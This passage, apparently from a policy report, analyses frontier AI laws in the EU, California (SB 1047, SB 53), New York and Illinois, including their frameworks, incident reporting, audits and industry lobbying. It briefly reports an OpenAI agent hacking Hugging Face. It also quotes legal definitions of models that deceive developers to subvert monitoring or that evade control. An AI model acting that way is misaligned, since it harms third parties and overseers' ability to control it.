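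Running such tests takes specialists, and the chairs had doubted that the AI Office would have enough of them. When they finished the Code, they backed a proposal to enlarge the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They also urged the Commission to bring its recruitment closer to that of Britain's institute, with higher pay and faster hiring, and asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. By August 2026 the Commission had introduced a whistleblower tool and a panel of 60 independent scientific experts, as Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports.

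## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed two frontier AI bills by Senator Scott Wiener. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 1047 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, which is much closer to what Anthropic and its main rivals were already doing. California is an unusually good test of the race-to-the-top theory because legislative staff recorded who supported SB 53, what changed in it and sometimes why.

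### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 basic operations and over $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, describes what SB 1047 would have required of their developers:

1. before training, adopt safety protocols, protect the model against cyberattacks and be able to shut the whole system down;
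2. before release, assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to prevent it;
3. withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk;
4. hire an outside auditor to check compliance with the law.

A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* adds that audits would have been annual and that developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for later violations, as the law firm Pillsbury also reported.

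In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and lobbying for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group now called Encode. None of them developed AI. But according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, Wiener presented the bill as a way to codify commitments large AI companies had already made.

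OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, although they had signed the White House and Seoul commitments. OpenAI argued that the bill would slow innovation and that frontier models should be regulated federally, while Meta warned that it would discourage companies from releasing models openly. The companies' voluntary practices did little to soften their opposition to a bill that added audits, liability and a ban on dangerous releases, even though such practices are supposed to make industry more willing to accept regulation.

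Anthropic took a middle position, offering in July 2024 to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned regulator and focus on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than punishing them beforehand for inadequate precautions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an early version that would have created a state body to oversee the development of these models. In August Wiener replaced that body with the board, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". He said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

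Anthropic's influence mostly weakened SB 1047. Its reasons were respectable, since nobody knew much about how to prevent an AI catastrophe and a new agency might have written bad rules. But Anthropic did not try to turn its pause commitment, the best known of any AI developer's, into law.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article. Newsom wrote in his veto message that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for rules based on evidence.

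SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue, so it does not really address Newsom's complaint about size. The two bills differ much more in what they require of the companies they cover.

### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Anthropic was among those who responded to the draft. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and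 colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors, many of them academics at Stanford and Berkeley.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on empirical research, historical analysis, and modelling and simulations. Its guiding principle is "trust but verify". One historical case it uses is the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. AI developers likewise know more than anyone else about their models, so Bommasani and colleagues wanted them to share their risk assessments with policymakers and outside experts.

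The group did not endorse any particular bill. Its main recommendations, which legislative staff and SB 53's sponsors quote at length, were to:

- make developers disclose the risks of their models, the protections they use, and the results of tests before release, including tests by outsiders;
- require developers to report incidents, and let users report them voluntarily;
- protect whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct even if it breaks no law;
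- concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to that from older tools such as search engines;
- choose thresholds that officials can revise or replace as the technology changes.

Anthropic's first policy had also compared its models with search engines, but the working group probably did not need Anthropic for that idea, since researchers had already been debating marginal risk. The recommendations as a whole resemble disclosure rules in other industries more than a responsible scaling policy. In particular, they don't tell developers to decide in advance when they would stop.

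### What SB 53 requires

*Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later changes such as fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the computing power at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

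The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risk from information available elsewhere in much the same form.

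A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

1. national and international standards and industry best practice;
2. thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it tests whether a model has reached them;
3. protections based on the results;
4. review of the tests and protections before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
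5. the use of outsiders to assess risks and protections;
6. updates to the framework;
7. security for unreleased model weights;
8. identification of critical safety incidents and responses to them;
9. internal governance to make sure staff follow these processes;
10. risks from internal use, including a model getting around human oversight.

The law requires developers to describe their approach to catastrophic risks, but leaves the choice of approach almost entirely to them. For example, a developer must discuss outside assessment, but the law does not require it to hire outside assessors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised the disclosures as an explanation of "whether and how" developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. A framework has to contain "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a developer could not publish a nearly empty page,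 but its protocols could be weak.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic details such as its release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and describe its other steps to fulfil the framework. The system cards that companies already publish with their models can serve as these reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

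A developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: unauthorised access to model weights that leads to injury or death, loss of control that leads to injury or death, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

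SB 53's reporting requirement leaves out many incidents. When an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the EU could treat the hack as a serious cybersecurity breach that was reportable under its Code, even though nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a break-in like that would probably be reportable only if the agent's conduct met the test for deception.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from *internal* use. They must do this every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

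The whistleblower rules protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees. Legislators removed contractors from the new rules.

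Summaries of SB 53 disagree about the maximum fine. *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer, gives $10 million for repeated violations. Under the statute, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and may not exceed $1 million per violation, even for repeat offences. The $10 million figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million among the amendments. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty.

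A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold. A single fine would have little effect on the largest developers, though fines for several violations could add up, and the damage to their reputation from a public lawsuit might be worse.

| Element | SB 1047, as the legislature passed it | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Safety protocols, available to the public with redactions | Framework on the company's website, with yearly reviews |
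| Capability thresholds | A legal test of whether the model could cause critical harm | Each company sets its own |
| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | Reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Whatever the company's framework promises |
| Halting condition | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None, unless the company writes one |
| Outside checks | Annual audits and a state board | A description of how the company uses outsiders, plus reports to the state |
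| Sanction for breach | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation |

### What happens when a company lowers a safeguard

According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the central mechanism of SB 53 is that each company chooses the standards and methods in its framework and must then follow them. The company can change them, but if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

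Suppose a company's framework promises that if a new model could help novices make a biological weapon, outside experts will spend four weeks trying to get dangerous advice from it. A rival is about to launch a similar product, and the company wants to finish the testing in one week.

If a company shortened a test required by its own safety framework and didn't disclose it, the company would violate SB 53, which requires it to follow that framework. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Falsely claiming in the transparency report that the full test had taken place would be a separate violation, unless the company made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

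The company could instead change the framework. Suppose it adopts a one-week test on 1 March, releases the model on 10 March, and publishes the new framework with its reasons on 31 March. It has met the 30-day deadline, but the public learns of the weaker rule three weeks after the launch. A careful reader might notice sooner from the transparency report, which is due by 10 March and must summarise the steps the company took. The statute doesn't specify which version binds the company between 1 and 31 March. A court could decide that the old promise remains in force until the company publishes its replacement, but the company's lawyers would surely argue otherwise.

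SB 53 sets no standard for a good justification. It would seem to be enough for a developer to say that a rival is about to launch, if that is true. No official has to approve the change, and the law gives the attorney general no power to stop a release on the grounds that the new test is too weak.

SB 53 is looser about when changes must be published than Anthropic's own first policy, which required the company to publish a change before acting on it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If SB 53 had been in force, that change would have been lawful, and Anthropic could have announced it as late as about three weeks after the launch.

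The company in the example could avoid the problem by never promising four weeks. SaferAI's researchers had already found that in many frameworks, developers write only that they "may consider" some important step, which is a hard promise to break. Now that a broken promise can lead to a fine, company lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones. SB 53 could therefore make frameworks more reliable but less demanding.

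SB 53 bars a company from publishing a strict policy while secretly following a weaker one, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object.

### Who shaped the text

SB 53's sponsors were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that also backed later bills in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was "a central figure" behind SB 53, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*. He had earlier worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, SB 1047's third sponsor. SB 53 came largely from the same senator and advocates as the bill Newsom had vetoed.

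The working group's report gave the duties on AI developers a new basis. The Senate first passed SB 53 on 28 May 2025, by 37 votes to none, three weeks before the final report. At that stage the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. Wiener added the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents while the bill was in the Assembly. In a letter quoted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors say the report "forms the foundation" of the bill and match one provision after another to the report's recommendations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also says that the law adopts key elements of the report.

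| Provision | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| Published framework | SB 1047's safety protocols, the companies' voluntary frameworks and the working group's call for transparency |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | SB 1047 |
| Revenue threshold of $500 million | Late amendments, which raised it from $100 million |
| Rules on internal use and cybersecurity | The working group, according to the sponsors |
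| Incident reports from developers and the public | The working group, though SB 1047 also covered incidents |
| Whistleblower protection | SB 1047 and the working group |

SB 53 matches the recommendations of the governor's experts, even in combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from everyone else. The sponsors did have an interest in tying the bill to those experts, since the governor had vetoed SB 1047 and could veto this bill too. They also say that some of what the framework must contain came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores companies on what they disclose.

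There is no sign that anyone copied the wording of Anthropic's policy. SB 53 has no AI Safety Levels, and it allows but does not require "multiple-tiered thresholds", a term that fits OpenAI's High and Critical levels equally well. SB 53 also sets a far lower bar for a catastrophe than Anthropic's first policy, which started at thousands of deaths. Drafters working from Anthropic's text would have had little reason to choose such a different figure.

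Wiener also narrowed the bill in several significant ways "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Besides lowering the fine, he dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers, and public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models. He also limited most incident reports to cases of actual harm.

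The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' list of opponents consists mostly of trade associations, such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, and includes no frontier developers. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that companies would waste time planning for speculative misuse. It also said that publishing details of safeguards could help attackers and competitors. In part of its letter, it criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that is not in the final law.

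### Does the law formalise existing practice?

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It gave its own policy and system cards as examples, and said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches.

The best support for this claim is a formal finding in the law itself, in which the California Legislature declares that the major developers have "already voluntarily established" the creation, use and publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. The Legislature adds that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, which is why it wants reporting to be compulsory. The bill's sponsors, who had no obvious reason to flatter the companies, also argued that it was in line with existing commitments and that its burdens were minimal compared with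 what large companies were already doing.

The voluntary frameworks helped the bill's supporters argue that its demands were reasonable. This is stronger evidence for the race to the top than the EU Code offers, because the legislators cite the companies' practice in the statute. But they credit the major developers as a group, without singling out Anthropic. By September 2025 most of the largest American developers had published frameworks, some because of the Seoul deadline.

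Anthropic's description is less accurate for the rest of the law. Before SB 53, companies didn't commonly report incidents to a state office within 15 days or send officials regular summaries of risks from internal use. Above all, they faced no fine for breaking a voluntary framework. Anthropic later summarised its proposal for a federal law as making it illegal to lie about compliance with a framework. SB 53 also makes it illegal not to comply.

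CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws up to June 2026, finds that the strongest proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. This fits the theory's prediction that legislators can more easily require what companies already do. It also suggests that a practice that no company follows, or that most dislike, may have little chance of becoming law this way. Several voluntary frameworks, including Anthropic's, contained a pause commitment, but SB 53 doesn't require one.

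### How large was Anthropic's role?

In October 2026 Calvin criticised Anthropic's conduct over the previous year. Amodei's reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists sacrifices the company had made for safety, starting with its support for SB 53. He writes that Anthropic "played a key role" in the bill when supporting regulation was politically dangerous, argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, and was "not the limiting factor" in the law's strength.

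The claim about political danger is well supported. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture*. OpenAI said only after the bill had passed that it could "live with it". After Newsom signed the law, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning using regulation for its own benefit. If Anthropic had cared only about its relations with Washington, it would not have taken a public position on the bill.

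In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed the EU Code or a federal agreement as complying with California's rules. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that in October, Calvin accused OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode, of using intimidation tactics to undermine SB 53. OpenAI said it issued the subpoena because Encode had supported Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. Whichever account is right, Encode, with three full-time employees, had more to lose from a legal fight than Anthropic did.

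It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's role was "key". Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the final amendments of 5 September, so the endorsement itself can't have shaped the text. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses did not list Anthropic among the supporters it had verified by 9 September, though the Assembly committee listed the company two days later. Anthropic may well have worked on the bill privately for months before endorsing it. If so, Wiener's correspondence or successive drafts with the company's comments could show what it changed.

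Anthropic's endorsement could also have helped SB 53 become law, though the legislature would probably have passed it anyway. The bill passed the Assembly by 45 to 7 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate by 29 to 8 in the final vote, close to the support SB 1047 had received a year earlier. Newsom's signature was less certain. Support from a leading Californian AI company made it easier for him to sign, but by then he also had a report from experts he had chosen and a much weaker bill. Because these changes came together, we can't tell from comparing the two bills how much Anthropic's support mattered.

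The public record partly supports the claim that Anthropic wanted a stronger law. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked that developers give more detail about their tests and protections and that regulators be able to update the rules. It also said the computing threshold might need to change so that the law doesn't miss powerful models. The request to let regulators update the rules is especially good evidence, because Wiener had just removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope. But Anthropic did not ask for the audits or the $10 million fines back, and it praised SB 53 for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. There is no public evidence that it wanted California to tell developers when to stop.

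Amodei is probably right that Anthropic was not the limiting factor, because the Assembly committee attributes the cuts to the bill's opponents. Calvin worked on the bill and could confirm or dispute the rest, but he made his criticisms before Amodei replied, and they did not include SB 53.

### The first frameworks and the first complaint

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's index.

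Anthropic's new framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. For each danger, it describes capability tiers and the company's approach to protections. It also covers incident response and the security of model weights. Anthropic says that it will use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its responsible scaling policy remains a voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

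Anthropic breaks the law if it breaks a promise in its compliance framework, but probably not if the promise appears only in its voluntary responsible scaling policy, unless it also makes a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The 30-day rule for changes also applies only to the compliance framework. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but that assurance doesn't extend to the responsible scaling policy. Two months later, Anthropic removed the pause commitment from that policy. It disclosed the change publicly, though SB 53 didn't clearly require it to.

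In Mowshowitz's summary, Calvin criticises Anthropic for being the first company to create a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy, and says the weaker one contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A company does need room to experiment in a voluntary policy without risking a lawsuit each time, and it might otherwise delete its more ambitious promises. But if other developers copy the arrangement, the law will bind them to their minimum standards and leave the more ambitious ones voluntary.

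The first public accusation of a breach came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity capability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

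The dispute shows how much depends on the way a company words its own commitments. The two sides only had to establish what OpenAI had promised to do before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, not whether the model was safe enough to release. A watchdog's accusation is also not a court finding, and the Midas Project can't bring a case itself because the statute gives only the attorney general that power.

Official information about how the law is working will arrive slowly. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish one on whistleblower reports. Both will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported them.

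## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law

New York and Illinois copied most of their frontier AI laws from SB 53. The differences help show how far a state will go beyond what developers already do. New York's legislature voted to ban unreasonably dangerous releases, but the governor had the ban removed before it took effect. Illinois required the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state had done.

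### The New York bill of June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It passed in June 2025, three months before SB 53. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a close reading of the bill, gives party totals that add up to 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly.

The bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from crimes that an AI model commits without meaningful human involvement. The companies would have had to:

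1. write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm;
2. describe their tests in detail, and keep records that would let outsiders repeat them;
3. withhold any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
4. report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The attorney general could also have asked to see the unredacted protocol, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

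Mowshowitz supported the bill and thought its burdens were small. He wrote of publishing protocols and taking other precautions that "most labs impacted already do this" and would only have to add the tests they intended to run. The release ban also had precedent, since several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, already had conditions for halting deployment in their own frameworks. MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* interprets the ban as covering only models that the developer itself judged too risky. But a company that broke its own condition risked only its reputation, while under the bill the attorney general could have sued it.

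### How California's wording replaced New York's

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers rewrite it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the agreed amendments on 6 January 2026, and she signed them on 27 March.

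The amendments repealed and replaced the article that Hochul had just signed. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, much of the new text came from California. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue, its definition of catastrophic risk, its four kinds of reportable incident and its ten subjects for a framework. It also repeats California's finding about the companies' voluntary frameworks, which mostly shows that New York's drafters worked from SB 53.

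| Element | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | Safety protocol, with redactions | Framework that describes the company's approach "in detail" |
| Capability thresholds | None set, but detailed tests for dangerous uses | Each company sets its own |
| Safeguards tied to the thresholds | Measures that appropriately reduce critical harm | Whatever the framework promises |
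| Halting condition | No release if the risk is unreasonable | None, unless the company writes one |
| Outside checks | Officials can see the full protocol | A new state office receives reports and can write rules |
| Sanction for breach | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The duty to report incidents also became narrower. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help novices make a biological weapon, the June bill would have required the developer to report the theft as clear evidence of increased risk, even if nobody had been hurt yet. The final law, like California's, requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

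Hochul asked for the changes, but it's less clear who persuaded her. The sponsors' statement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), blames "tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" and says they spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. Mowshowitz reports that the venture capital firm a16z circulated a memo against the bill before it passed. This evidence does not show that a frontier developer requested any particular cut.

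The final law is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can be up to three times as high. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them and pay for a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. That office can write rules and may consider requiring further disclosures, so New York could tighten its reporting rules without passing another law. But the law leaves out SB 53's whistleblower protections. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

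In both California and New York, the legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases by a wide margin, and the governor stopped it. Legislators were evidently willing to require more than routine disclosure. The governors brought the final laws closer to what companies were already doing.

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois was the third state to adopt the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in early July 2026. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers the same large developers as SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to have an audit start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes large enough after that date has 90 days before its audit duty begins.

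The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency. Those rules require the developer to publish and follow a framework, report on new models, send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and make no misleading statements about safety. The auditor also assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. The audit report must describe any material breach, explain the reasons for it and recommend improvements.

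The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It gets access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises.

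Suppose again that a company promises four weeks of outside testing and stops after one. The auditor should find the breach in the test records and report it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act sets no penalty for an unfavorable audit, but the attorney general could use the report as a lead and sue the company for breaking its framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that skips the audit risks the same fines.

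If the company had promised only one week, it would pass, because the auditor does not have to judge whether a promise would keep anyone safe. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Act as a shift from transparency to verification. That is fair, but the company still writes its own standard, as it does under SB 53.

The redactions are another weakness. The Act entitles officials to the audit report "with redactions", which the developer makes to protect things like trade secrets and security. It doesn't clearly entitle them to the full report, even when they doubt a redaction is necessary.

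### California's rules for auditors

The Illinois Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but AI safety has few of these. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other trade groups told legislators that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in delaying audits, but a staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), took the objection seriously. It lists several California bills, including SB 53, that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, and suggests that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and what standards they must apply.

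In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills meant to fill this gap. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new commission set the standards. As passed, it requires the state's Government Operations Agency to certify verification organisations by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Illinois's audit duty begins the same day, so developers there might choose from California's list, although Illinois does not require it.

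The version of SB 813 that the committee considered on 1 July didn't require any developer to undergo an assessment. It set standards at two levels, one for complying with the law and a higher one that developers could use to show they had substantially exceeded its requirements.

Developers do not seem to have led this effort. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, and no frontier developer registered as a supporter for the July hearing. TechNet opposed the bill, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of SB 53's sponsors, said they would support the bill if it were amended. Some developers may have backed it later, but by then others had written most of it.

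Even a certified auditor may depend on the company it examines. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. Illinois bans financial interests between auditors and developers, but its law does not specify whether such access counts as one.

### Where the audit duty came from

The idea of a compulsory annual audit had been circulating for about two years before Illinois enacted it.

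| Proposal | Date | What happened to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | 2024 | Governor vetoed the bill |
| Illinois's HB 3506 | February 2025 | Bill did not become law |
| Drafts of New York's RAISE Act | 2025 | Absent from the final law |
| Drafts of California's SB 53 | 2025 | Author removed it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | May 2026 | Became law |

Representative Daniel Didech, who became SB 315's chief sponsor in the House, had already proposed audits in HB 3506, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), which he introduced fifteen months before SB 315 passed. HB 3506 was stricter in some ways. It would have let the attorney general inspect unredacted documents and required auditors to point out passages in a company's protocol that were too vague to check. SB 315 does not specifically ask auditors to do this, although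 a company could make an audit easier to pass by keeping its promises vague.

The wording of these bills suggests a common source. HB 3506, the June version of the RAISE Act and the SB 53 draft that included audits all used the term "safety and security protocol" for the company's document, though none of the three leading developers used that name for its own framework. HB 3506 and the SB 53 draft both required developers to "retain" a third-party auditor and give it any materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and SB 315 uses similar language. The Secure AI Project backed bills in all three states, so advocates may well have carried the audit clause from one state to the next. Testimony from SB 315's drafters would be better evidence, but the bill doesn't list their names.

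HB 3506 also shows some influence from voluntary commitments. It called for companies to state the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed intolerable", the phrase used in the Seoul commitments. Those commitments did not include audits, so the audit duty must have come from somewhere else.

Anthropic came closest to having such an audit already. In October 2024 it promised a yearly outside review that covers much the same ground as an Illinois audit. But California's legislature had already passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits. Other developers had done little to make audits a normal practice.

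The companies' support probably helped SB 315 pass. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it publicly, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes, whereas OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic had argued since March 2024 that outside testing should eventually become a legal requirement, but at that time it wanted to try out prototypes first. Its detailed proposal for mandatory independent evaluation appeared in June 2026, after both Illinois chambers had voted. The proposal went further than SB 315 by also requiring the evaluator to say whether it agreed with the developer's assessment of the risks.

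New York may adopt a similar requirement. On 15 May, Gounardes introduced a bill (New York State Senate, 2026) that would add annual verification to the RAISE Act and, from 2029, require the state to accredit the verifiers. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 six days later, so the two bills look more like parallel attempts to restore provisions that earlier bills had lost than like a case of Gounardes copying an enacted law.

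Outside proposals therefore explain the audit duty better than developers' practice does, and the similar clauses suggest that it spread because states copied one another. This counts against the idea that lawmakers require only what companies already do, since hardly any developers had promised the annual outside audit that Illinois now requires. No state has required developers to halt deployment under certain conditions, though several had promised to do so. This is probably because an audit takes some money and staff time, while a developer that halts deployment could lose its place among the leading developers.

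## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, 2026

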